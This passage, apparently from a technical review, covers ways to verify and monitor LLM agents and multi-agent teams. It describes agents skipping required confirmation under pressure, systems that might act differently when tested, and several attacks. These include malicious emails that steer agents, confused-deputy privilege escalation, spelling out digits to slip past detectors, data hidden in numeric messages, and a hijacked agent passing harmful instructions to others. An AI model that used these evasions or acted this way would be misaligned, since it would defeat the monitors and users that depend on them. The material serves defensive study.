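| warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warning the agent led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping it at a threshold of 0.5. Stopping it at 0.9 prevented most unsafe runs but left the robot nearly useless. Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, and cite the 65 per cent fall in unsafe behaviour from these warnings. But they caution that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

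The driving tests used Apollo, a system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and has no language model. ProbGuard predicted the violation in all seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms in safe scenarios, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. The shortest warning came too late to use, because the calculation alone takes about 0.1 seconds. At a threshold of 0.7, the longest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but ProbGuard also raised false alarms in every safe scenario, which makes early warnings in the dangerous ones easy to achieve.

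### What the chain leaves out

ProbGuard's calculation replaces the robot, the kitchen and the language model with a chain whose states are combinations of a few yes-or-no answers. Engineers who accept a probability are therefore still using a simplified model here, contrary to the common claim that they can keep the real agents. The chain is also less cautious than an over-approximation, whose errors can only cause false alarms. Because the chain averages over all the situations that share a state, it can overstate the risk in some and understate it in others.

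Suppose the four-state agent reads a malicious email at the start of one run in five. In those runs, "risky" leads to "unsafe" with probability 0.42 and to "finished" with probability 0.08. In the other runs, these probabilities are 0.02 and 0.48. A chain learned from all the runs would have the probabilities in the table above, and its overall estimate of 5 per cent would be correct. But the monitor would report a risk of 12.5 per cent whenever the agent was in the risky state. The true risk is 52.5 per cent if the agent has read the email and 2.5 per cent if it has not.

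More data would not correct this, because the chain has no state that records the email. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their PAC bound does not cover an abstraction that omits something relevant. Developers could add the condition "has read a malicious email", but only if the monitor can recognize such emails, and each new yes-or-no condition can double the number of states.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) offers ways to test a chain before relying on it. Its software groups similar steps into states, then compares a chain in which the next state depends only on the current one with a chain in which it depends on the last two. If the second chain's better fit justifies its extra parameters, the Markov property is doubtful. The software also learns a chain from half of the runs and checks whether the chain predicts how quickly the other half succeed. On seven controlled sets of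 runs, the predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was off by at most 0.053. The paper leaves tests on runs from real benchmarks to future work. Looking back two steps may also miss the effect of an email that arrived fifty steps earlier.

There is some evidence that small abstractions can capture useful patterns. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts compact finite-state machines from records of language-model agents and uses them to predict the agents' next steps and failures. This recorded behaviour is therefore much more regular than the number of possible contexts would suggest, but the agents may behave differently in situations the records do not include.

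Engineers can avoid the abstraction by running the real agent many times and counting the failures. If 5 of 100 runs end badly, the estimated failure rate is 5 per cent, and this estimate doesn't require the Markov property. But it doesn't show how dangerous a particular run has become halfway through, and establishing a very low failure rate takes a huge number of runs.

### Asking the language model in every state

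Another approach simplifies the world and keeps the language model. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) starts with a Markov decision process that exactly describes a small artificial world. Its tool turns the current state into a prompt, asks the language model for an action, and adds every state that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until none are left. The resulting Markov chain contains no estimated probabilities, and Storm calculates the exact risk from it.

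One of the worlds is a frozen lake of 16 squares, where an agent has to reach a frisbee without falling through a hole but slips sideways two times out of three. Four of the five language models tested fell in with a probability of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a neural network trained by trial and error. The fifth, Mistral 7B, never fell in, but it never reached the frisbee either, because it could reach only four squares and the frisbee is at least six moves from the start. It would still score best of all on a specification that covers only the holes.

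These were small language models running on an ordinary computer, so the scores indicate little about current agents. The method's limits matter more. It requires a fixed random seed, so that the same prompt always gets the same answer, and it shows the language model only the current state. It needs a separate call to the language model for every state. The largest completed check covered 691 states in about 11 minutes, but one language model that reasons at length before answering took over four hours for 17 states.

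The result is exact only for one language model with one prompt in one artificial world. If a developer adds a sentence to the prompt, any of the chosen actions could change, so the tool has to rebuild the chain.

### Detectors that fail together

When an agent proposes an action, Solko-Breslin and colleagues' monitor calculates how likely that action is to break a rule, given everything the agent has done so far. It doesn't predict what the agent will do. The uncertainty comes from imperfect tools, such as a classifier that detects confidential data.

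An ordinary reference monitor needs yes-or-no answers, so it has to round such probabilities. Suppose a rule forbids sending confidential information to an outside service, and the agent wants to send text based on two messages. A classifier gives a probability of 0.45 that the first is confidential and 0.25 that the second is. With a cut-off of 0.5, the monitor treats both as not confidential and allows the action. But the probability that at least one is confidential is about 0.59 if the two are independent, and can be as high as 0.7 if they are not.

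The monitor uses Datalog, a language of if-then rules, to describe how information moves. In one example, an agent uses a tool to remove confidential data from file A, merges the result with file B, and sends the merged file to another company. File A contains confidential data with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and the removal tool fails with probability 0.1. Confidential data leaks if A contains it and the tool fails, or if B contains it.

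To find the highest possible probability of a leak, the monitor needs two facts about any events with probabilities p and q:

- Both happen with probability at most p or q, whichever is smaller.
- At least one happens with probability at most p + q, or 1 if the sum is larger.

File A therefore causes a leak with probability at most 0.1, and the total probability of a leak is at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If all the events were independent, these probabilities would be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. A company that blocks actions with a risk of 30 per cent or more would block this one if it used the upper bound, but allow it if it assumed independence.

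The difference can be much larger when safety depends on several checks, as with the two detectors described earlier that each miss 1 per cent of leaks. If five such checks failed independently, all five would miss only one leak in ten billion, but in the worst case they would still all miss 1 per cent. This worst case is realistic if all the checks use the same software, because a tool that misses an account number once will probably miss it again.

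Longer runs have too many combinations of events for an exact calculation. Forty yes-or-no facts have more than a trillion combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues keep only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, which is 820 numbers. Every real situation produces a set of numbers that satisfies the equations, but some sets that satisfy them match no real situation. The highest risk over all these sets is therefore at least as high as the true worst case. This is also over-approximation, but of probabilities instead of runs.

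The researchers tested the method on recorded agent runs, including 197 sequences of terminal commands to which they added a final step that sends a file. The table shows the percentage of actions each method blocked among those whose worst-case risk was above the threshold:

| Method | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound without assuming independence | 100% | 100% | 100% |
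| Independence, with probabilities drawn from each fact's possible range | 60.0% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| Independence, with the highest possible probabilities | 95.8% | 83.0% | 93.9% |
| Rounding each probability to yes or no | 71.6% | 70.2% | 93.9% |

The second row overstates the error caused by assuming independence, because drawing probabilities from the whole range also lowers the estimated risk. The third row removes this effect. The independence assumption alone caused the monitor to miss 4 to 17 per cent of the actions it should have blocked.

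Assuming independence can also make a monitor too strict. If confidential files tend to occur together, the chance that at least one of several files is confidential is lower than independence implies. In a version of the test where all the input files were related in this way, 39 per cent of the actions this monitor blocked at a threshold of 0.2 should have gone through. The new method can account for these relationships when they are known, and only about 2 per cent of its blocks were unnecessary.

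The new method took an average of 0.2 seconds on the terminal commands, compared with 1 second for an earlier sound method, but it was slower on another set of problems. The test measured how closely the bound matches the exact worst case, not whether it prevents real leaks. The researchers generated the classifiers' probabilities and the tools' failure rates at random, and they excluded the longest runs because the exact answer was too hard to compute.

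Long runs also weaken the bound. If an agent merges 20 files that are each confidential with probability 0.05, the bound reaches 1, so a monitor would block the action at any threshold. If the files were independent, the probability that at least one is confidential would be 64 per cent, but using that figure requires evidence of independence. Agents that write their own scripts cause another difficulty, because the monitor needs a rule for how each command moves information, and nobody can write rules for programs that do not yet exist.

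### When the probabilities change

All these estimates describe the conditions under which the data was collected. Suppose a company gives the four-state agent a harder kind of task, which doubles its probability of moving from "working" to "risky" to 0.08 and lowers its probability of finishing to 0.02. The risk of becoming unsafe rises from 5 to 13.3 per cent, but a monitor using the old chain still reports 5. An estimate can also be too high for ordinary conditions. Wang and colleagues chose driving scenarios that tend to produce violations, so the 47 per cent risk of collision their chain gives a slow car in one left turn is not an estimate of the risk in an ordinary left turn.

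Updating the language model can change every probability at once. ProbGuard does not learn during deployment, so its developers would have to record new runs. The method of Solko-Breslin and colleagues is less vulnerable to updates because its bound depends on the agent's actual commands, not a forecast of them. But if one of the tools is itself a language model, updating that model can change the tool's failure rate.

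Attackers are a bigger threat to these estimates, because they choose the circumstances instead of leaving them to chance. In the example of the malicious email, the overall risk was 5 per cent because only one run in five included the email. An attacker who sends it every time raises the risk to 21 per cent without changing the agent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers cannot affect how often the tools fail. This is reasonable if the tools receive only trusted input or can withstand manipulation. But a detector that misses 1 per cent of account numbers in ordinary documents may miss nearly all of them if an attacker gets the agent to spell out the digits as words.

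Other agents can also make an estimate wrong by adapting. Suppose a purchasing agent's chain is estimated from months in which suppliers' agents never changed their quotes. Then one supplier's agent discovers that the purchasing agent accepts higher quotes after approval, and starts raising its quote after approval on every order. The purchasing agent's software hasn't changed, but the old probabilities no longer describe what happens to it.

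Engineers can allow for this by leaving the other agents' decisions open and assuming the worst, as in probabilistic ATL. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) does so for games in which agents act at the same time. One example is a drone that can reach its target safely with at least 95 per cent probability, whatever other aircraft do. The paper also assumes the worst case within stated margins of error for the estimated probabilities, as Berthon and colleagues do, and adds algorithms for this to an existing tool, PRISM-games. The guarantee holds even when the other agents adapt, provided the formal model includes every move they can make and the true probabilities lie within the margins.

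That requires a formal model of the whole group, which brings back state explosion. An abstraction with 32 states is manageable for one agent, but five such agents have about 34 million joint states, most of which would not appear in 30 recorded runs. Koohestani leaves stochastic games for teams of agents to future work. The experiments by Wang and colleagues, Gross and colleagues, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues each monitored or checked a single agent, so they don't show how accurate such estimates would be for a team.

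## Agents that are safe one by one and unsafe together

Even a flawless check of each agent can miss a failure, because agents together can do things that none can do alone. Suppose a company forbids sending customer data outside its systems. Its records agent can read customer records but cannot send anything outside. Its mail agent can email anyone but cannot open the records. Neither agent can break the rule alone, but together they can if the records agent passes customer data to the mail agent, which then emails it outside the company.

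Then the records agent sends the mail agent a message saying that three customers are still waiting for their boilers, and includes their names and phone numbers. The mail agent pastes the message into an email asking the supplier for a delivery date. Both agents have stayed within their permissions, but the customers' data has left the company.

An attacker can exploit the same gap. In the confused deputy problem, a program with few permissions gets a program with more permissions to misuse them. Ji and Wu (2026) demonstrate a version of this among language-model agents in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes how the problem can arise when one agent retrieves untrusted text and forwards a summary to another agent that can act on it.

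A model checker that examined both agents together would immediately find the leak in the example. But state explosion makes it impractical to examine all the agents together in larger teams.

### Proving the whole from its parts

Assume-guarantee reasoning is the standard way to avoid building the combined system. Cliff Jones published an early version in 1983, for programs that interfere with one another. An engineer writes a contract for each component, which consists of an assumption about what the component receives and a guarantee about what it does. The proof then has two parts:

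1. Each component keeps its guarantee as long as its assumption holds.
2. The guarantees of the other components imply that assumption. Proving this is known as discharging the assumption.

For safety properties, induction keeps this reasoning from being circular when two agents each rely on the other. If every agent has kept its guarantee up to step n, every assumption has held up to step n, so every agent also keeps its guarantee at step n + 1. Liveness properties need more care. If two agents each promise to write to the other once they have received a message, both can keep their promises while waiting forever without writing.

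The method works well on ordinary software. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) applies it to large programs by giving each function a contract, and reports finding bugs in real device drivers that a model checker could not find when examining the whole program at once.

It also works for the two agents if their messages have a fixed format. Suppose the mail agent only has to order stock, and the orchestrator delivers a message from the records agent only if it consists of one of 50 product codes and a quantity from 1 to 1,000.

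| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Records agent and orchestrator | none | the mail agent receives only a product code and a quantity |
| Mail agent | it receives no text from the customer records | its emails contain no text copied from the customer records |

The mail agent's guarantee holds whatever language model it uses, because the agent cannot copy text it has never received. A product code and a quantity contain no such text, so the assumption is satisfied.

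This specification rules out less than it appears to, because numbers can carry information too. There are 50,000 possible messages, so each can convey about 15.6 bits. A ten-digit phone number takes about 33.2 bits, so a records agent working for an outsider could encode one in three orders. Schroeder de Witt warns that agents may hide information in messages that look harmless even to an observer who sees all of them. The company could close this channel by having an ordinary program with no access to the records calculate the quantities from stock levels.

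If the records agent writes in English instead, the second part of the proof fails, because a message may then contain any text, including customer data. The engineer could only assume that the agent will use good judgement, as with the approving agent and forged invoices, and no other component's guarantee implies that it will.

A classifier that checks the messages would give a probability instead. If each message is free of customer data with probability at least 0.999, then 100 messages are all free of it with probability at least 0.9, even if the errors are related. For 1,000 messages, the bound drops to zero. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that language-model agents need probabilistic contracts like this.

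Researchers have begun to write contracts for single agents. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) turns contracts about an agent's tool calls into automata that can check each call. It leaves contracts between agents to future work, and Dantas and colleagues also list them as an open problem.

### Spera's theorem

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, presents the failure as a theorem. It uses these definitions:

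- A capability is something a system can do, such as reading customer records.
- A rule (S, T) means that a system with all the capabilities in the set S also gains those in the set T.
- The closure cl(A) contains the capabilities in A and everything the rules add, applied until nothing new appears.
- A set A is safe if cl(A) contains no capability from a forbidden set F.

The theorem states that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe, and an example with three capabilities proves it. Let u₁ be "read customer records", u₂ "send data outside" and f "leak customer data". Suppose f is forbidden and the only rule is ({u₁, u₂}, {f}). Then cl({u₁}) = {u₁} and cl({u₂}) = {u₂} are both safe, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f} is unsafe because it contains f.

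Agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together because some rules require two capabilities at once. If every rule required only one, anything a team could reach could also be reached by one of its members alone, so a team of safe agents would also be safe.

Checking pairs of agents can also miss unsafe groups. For example, a leak might require an encrypted file, its key and an internet connection. If three agents each have one of these, no two of them can cause the leak, but all three together can.

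Spera concludes that the failure "cannot be patched by better component design". This goes further than the theorem, which shows only that some safe sets become unsafe when combined. The theorem takes the rules as given, but engineers can change them. With a fixed message format, for example, a team that can read records and send email could no longer copy the records into an email. The formal model also assumes that a team has all its members' capabilities and never loses any, so it would classify the records agent and the mail agent as unsafe together even if they could not communicate.

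The theorem also doesn't rule out checking the team as a whole. Spera's algorithm calculates the closure of the combined set in time proportional to the size of the list of rules. If the combined set is safe, every subset of it is safe too, so one check covers every subgroup. Assume-guarantee reasoning also remains valid, because it requires a separate proof that the members' contracts fit together and doesn't infer that a team is safe just because each member is safe alone.

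Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of permissions for decades. The practical difficulty is listing the rules. In 900 recorded tasks from two benchmarks, 42.6 per cent contained a step that required several capabilities at once. Such rules are therefore common, but the figure does not show how many are dangerous. One of Spera's examples is booking a flight, which requires both a price and a visa check.

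### A laboratory run by seven agents

Language-model agents pass on instructions as well as data, so a harmful instruction can spread. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemical laboratory in which seven agents worked together by exchanging messages. An attacker took over one agent and used it to steer the others towards a harmful goal. Some agents passed on the malicious instructions, which could then reach agents that the attacker had never contacted.

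The researchers measured robustness, essentially the share of runs in which the team did not carry out the malicious instructions. They ran 36 simulations for each combination of language model and defence, and the figures below combine results from several models.

| Defence | Robustness |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| False memories of having handled malicious instructions safely (two versions) | 83.3% and 90.0% |
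| A general safety instruction (two versions) | 87.2% and 87.8% |

The defences helped, but they also tended to make the agents worse at working together. With 36 runs, even a difference of 13 percentage points for a single language model could be due to chance. An attacker who fails 90 per cent of the time can try again, and seven independent attempts are more likely than not to include a success. The language models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may resist such instructions more often, but the defences would still rely on the agents' judgement.

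A team's architecture, such as its roles, memory or message routes, can also change what its members agree to do. The LessWrong forum post *architecture matters for multi agent security* describes turning three misuse tests for single agents into tests for teams and running them with six language models. On the same task, a language model could go from refusing to complying when only the architecture changed. The architecture that was safest in one environment was the riskiest in another. Evidence that an agent refuses harmful requests when it works alone is therefore a poor basis for a contract with other agents.

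### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control, the labelling of data that CaMeL uses within one agent's program, can make some guarantees hold for a whole team without anyone having to judge what a message means. As *SPA* (2026) explains, confidentiality labels record how sensitive information is, and integrity labels record how far to trust it. Between agents, confidentiality labels work like this:

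1. When the records agent opens a customer record, the orchestrator labels everything in the agent's context "customer data".
2. Every message the agent writes from then on gets the same label, whatever the text.
3. When the mail agent receives such a message, its own context gets the label too.
4. The email tool refuses to send anything outside for an agent whose context has the label.

By induction, nothing derived from a customer record leaves through the email tool, no matter how many agents pass it on or how they phrase it. The proof assumes that the records are labeled correctly from the start and that agents can communicate only through channels that pass labels along.

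The labels have to be this broad because nobody can reliably trace which part of a language model's input affected which part of its output. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that, for now, engineers can only assume the output has all the labels of the input.

A similar rule limits the damage from malicious instructions. *Conflux* (2026) records every person or agent whose information reached a proposed action, and allows the action only if all of them have permission for it. If a supplier's email influences a request to open customer records, the system blocks the request because the supplier has no right to see those records. Untrusted text may still influence what agents do, as the rule is meant only to stop it from giving anyone extra powers.

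*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves an information-flow guarantee called noninterference for every agent that can be written in a small programming language. Roughly, if two runs start with different secrets but the same public information, the probabilities of their public outputs are the same. The paper calls the guarantee probabilistic, which here means that secrets have no effect on these probabilities, not that a small chance of a leak is allowed. The guarantee doesn't cover whether a run finishes, so an agent that stops responding whenever a customer is in debt could still reveal who is in debt.

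The main drawback is label creep, the spread of labels until they block useful work. After one message about a customer, the mail agent can't email anyone outside, even about the office party. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measured this in simulations without language models. The simulations divided the tool calls in random tasks, mostly 20 calls per task, among 5 to 20 agents. They counted the calls that either brought in sensitive data or were made by an agent that already had the "sensitive" label.

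Labels spread further when all messages went through a central agent than when agents could write to each other directly. With five agents and four sensitive calls per task, the share of labelled calls was about 5 percentage points higher in the central layout than in an ideal layout with exactly the connections the task required. Using more agents reduced the spread, since each has a separate context, but it added connections to monitor. Five fully connected agents have 10 connections, and 20 have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also reduced the spread.

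No layout completely prevented the spread. The researchers counted labelled calls, not blocked ones, so a real company could lose less useful work than the counts suggest. They conclude that systems also need declassification, a controlled way to remove labels.

A fixed message format can serve this purpose. The orchestrator could remove the label from a message that contains only a product code and a quantity, provided the company accepts that each message may reveal up to 15.6 bits. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests another option, labels that estimate how much sensitive information an output contains. These labels would let more harmless work through, but the guarantee would depend on the accuracy of the estimates.

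### Typed messages and divided budgets

Fixed formats and rules about the order of messages can guarantee other properties of a team. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* illustrates this with a planner, a human reviewer, an executor and an orchestrating agent. The orchestrating agent needs the reviewer's comments before the executor's result. If each agent handled the first message to arrive, a quick result could reach the orchestrating agent before the comments, and the run could not finish correctly. The software that derives each agent's program therefore adds a message from the planner telling the orchestrating agent whether to expect a review, so that it waits for the comments if one is expected.

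A proof checked in Lean shows that teams built this way never deadlock, whatever the language models write. But agents that act in the prescribed order can still do the wrong thing. In this example, the executor may carry out the plan while the reviewer is still reading it, because the reviewer's comments go to the orchestrating agent, not the executor.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) enforces the order of actions by offering an agent only the tools allowed at each stage. In tests based on τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent was supposed to change a booking only after the customer had said "yes", and simulated customers pressed it to skip this step. An ordinary agent using Claude Haiku 5.5 made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs, and one using GPT-4.1 did so in 13 of 50. The Concordat agents made none and completed about as many tasks. Their zero was guaranteed, because the software that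 offered the tools used the same test for "yes" as the researcher who counted the violations. That test looks only for the word itself, so it would accept "yes, but not that one".

*Concordat* also guarantees that a team's total budget never exceeds the original, however many agents join. An agent that hands over work must transfer part of its own budget to the new agent, so an agent with 50,000 tokens that gives away 20,000 has 30,000 left. An early version of the software accepted negative amounts, so the same agent could hand over −20,000 tokens and end up with 70,000. The guarantee holds only if no transfer is negative, which the software now checks.

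### Choosing among ten answers

Labels and formats restrict what agents can pass on, but they don't make an answer correct. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) addresses teams in which several agents do the same job and some of them lie. Its method, SecMAS, converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how similar each pair of answers is, on a scale from −1 to 1. With m agents, of which at most f are malicious, it scores each answer by its total similarity to the m − f − 2 answers closest to it. The manager agent uses the answer with the highest score.

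The researchers prove that the chosen answer is probably close to the correct one if honest answers are. If every honest answer has a similarity of more than 1 − ε to the correct answer, the chosen one has a similarity of more than 1 − C²ε, where

C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2) / (m − 2f − 1))

The formula requires m to be at least 2f + 2, so honest agents must outnumber malicious ones by at least two. With ten agents, two of them malicious, C² is about 10.2. If honest answers have a similarity above 0.99, the chosen answer's similarity is above about 0.90. But if honest answers are only known to have a similarity above 0.9, the bound for the chosen answer falls to about −0.02, which guarantees almost nothing.

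The tests used 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. A language model wrote the tasks and reference answers, and another checked the answers. Each team had a manager and four groups of ten agents, with two malicious agents in one of the groups. When teams combined answers in other ways, such as having the manager summarize them, the attackers succeeded in up to 100 per cent of tasks. With SecMAS, their success rate was close to zero, even when they knew how SecMAS worked.

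These results are much better than you would expect from the theorem alone, but SecMAS was configured for two malicious agents, the true number. The method also needs most honest agents to be right, and agents that share a language model may share its mistakes, just as related detectors can miss the same leak. Answers with similar wording can also differ in important ways, such as a payment of 900 dollars instead of 100. And SecMAS would not stop the leak of customer data, because neither the records agent nor the mail agent gave a wrong answer.

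## Software proofs written by AI and the proposal for guaranteed safe AI

A team of agents that compares answers can still settle on a wrong one. If an agent instead returns a mathematical proof in a formal language, a small program called a proof checker can check every step, so no vote is needed. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. The checker's result doesn't depend on how many agents worked on the proof or whether an attacker misled some of them.

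In 2026, companies used this method to prove properties of widely used software in weeks. Some researchers want similar guarantees for what AI systems do in the physical world. Reducing the work needed to write proofs helps provide those guarantees only to the extent that this work was the obstacle.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of powerful AI systems should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee. It would have three components:

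- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces evidence that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

Jeannin and colleagues' work on aircraft fits this scheme. Their world model was a set of equations for two aircraft and a pilot, their specification ruled out near mid-air collisions, and their verifier was KeYmaera X. Dalrymple and colleagues want to apply the scheme to far more general systems, including ones more intelligent than people. They argue that tests cannot provide enough assurance, because conditions change after deployment and a capable system might recognize a test and behave differently during it. They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering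 theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

The guarantee in "guaranteed safe AI" can be probabilistic. The verifier may supply a proof that covers every input, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that improves with more computation. The world model can also combine probabilities with nondeterministic choices. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using nondeterministic choices to model people, since nobody can predict people accurately.

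They rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would provide. A neural network that simulates the world in a way no one understands is at level 1. Level 3 is for models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is for models proven to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Specifications have their own scale, from none at level 0 to a complete description of everything people want at level 7. The rule for the repaired payment step would be at level 3, which is for limited properties that are fairly easy to write down.

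An inaccurate world model weakens the guarantee. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system is safe for n steps. The system is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1 in 10,000 and the system takes one step a second, this bound falls to about 37 per cent after 10,000 steps, which take less than three hours. To keep the bound at 99 per cent for that long, ε would have to be about 1 in a million.

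### Proofs that reach down to the hardware

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a stronger proposal in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argue that proof is the only way to control AI systems more intelligent than people, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is mathematically impossible. In their design, an AI system delivers each program with a proof that the program meets human requirements. Special chips check the proof and run the program only if the proof is valid. For neural networks, they hope that other AI systems can extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

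The argument from impossibility holds only if the formal model matches the machine. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program could change data it had no permission to write by rapidly and repeatedly reading nearby memory cells. A proof that assumes memory changes only when a program writes to it doesn't cover this attack. One remedy is to derive the formal model of the chip from physics, which would put the model at level 4. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building such models in layers, much as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms, but they acknowledge that the computation would be immense.

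Dalrymple pursued a more limited version at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024. ARIA planned for a "gatekeeper" to check an AI system's proposed actions against a world model and a specification for one field, such as managing an electricity network. The design resembles the reference monitors described earlier but adds predictions about the physical consequences of each action.

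Tegmark's foundation has meanwhile been working on ordinary software. In slides from 2026, Tegmark describes a project to verify a cryptographic library in Lean, with a tool that lists every gap and unproved assumption and classifies the reason for each.

### From person-years to weeks

seL4, the core of an operating system, is the usual benchmark for how much work a software proof takes. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. The work averaged about half a working day per line of code.

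AI first reduced this effort by helping human experts. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified part of Move, a language for blockchain programs. He wrote 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days, which he would have needed an estimated five to six months to do without AI. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight.

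Agents then took over most of the proof writing. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports 22 proofs that parts of liblzma, a widely used compression library, never read or write memory they shouldn't, provided that callers respect each function's contract. The work took 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days, and people kept control of the contracts and formal models. The verification tool could not handle the structure of one function, so its proof covers a rewritten version.

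Memory safety is a narrow property. In 2024, an attacker hid a backdoor in liblzma by tampering with the library's build files. Proofs about the decoder's source code would not have revealed the backdoor.

### Test programs that cannot crash

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much larger project with Theorem, a company that specializes in formal methods. It began with fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data to a library and watch for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source software. Anthropic and Theorem proceeded as follows:

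1. They turned each fuzz test into a specification: for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.
2. Claude wrote a proof for Rocq, a proof checker.
3. Rocq's core checked the proof against the specification.

The proof covers all of the more than 10¹⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of this size, whereas random testing can try only a tiny fraction of them.

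EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs for 123 libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) gives their total length as 180 million lines. OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a proof size of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

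While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One bug was a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where Claude changed the code, the proof covers the corrected version, so users don't benefit until they update. Claude failed to prove some targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those.

The project could grow so large partly because nobody had to work out what each library was for. The specification "it never crashes" means the same for every library, and developers had already written the tests. But a compression library that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy that specification. The seL4 proof is much stronger because it establishes that the code does exactly what its specification requires, so the two costs are not directly comparable. Claude did prove one result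 of this stronger kind when it showed that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard.

The proofs also assume that the test programs run on a RISC-V processor, in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory and under a formal model of Linux. Anthropic acknowledges that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", two other families of processor. Because there is only one thread, the proofs don't have to cover interleaving, which caused the failure in the purchasing system.

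The choice of processor makes a large difference to the work of verification. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about an x86 program that uses glibc, a standard library on Linux. Even the function that compares two pieces of text has 316 instructions in the x86 version Leip's team had to verify, compared with 14 in the simpler library compiled for RISC-V. The proof covers every run of the program, but it assumes one specific processor and no outside interference. It also allows the program to crash during startup, before its main part begins.

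### A test program for Signal

Google DeepMind attempted a more demanding specification. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. They verified these properties in the instructions that the processor executes.

AlphaProof Code is itself a multi-agent system. One agent writes specifications in Lean under human guidance, and a team of other agents searches for proofs. Lean's core accepts a proof only if it establishes the approved specification. The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust: the specifications and a description of how the processor works. (The description of the company's announcement, by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal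 Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, gives "over three million" instead.)

The proofs establish four properties:

- Handshake secrecy: an eavesdropper cannot learn the secret that two people agree on when they start a chat.
- Authentication: a message comes from the person it appears to come from.
- Forward secrecy: an attacker who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages.
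- Post-compromise security: after a theft of keys, the chat becomes secure again once the two people have exchanged fresh ones.

Most of these results are what cryptographers call computational proofs, which show that an attacker with limited computing power has only a negligible chance of success if the underlying mathematical problems are hard to solve. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, even though a machine has checked every step. A separate symbolic proof, which assumes that encryption cannot be broken, covers handshake secrecy against a future attacker with a quantum computer.

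EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the four-week project verified a small command-line tool linked to libsignal, not the Signal app, and that the proofs exclude key generation. If a phone produced predictable keys, an attacker could read the messages even though every theorem still held. *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026) notes that the proofs also exclude group chats and Signal's servers.

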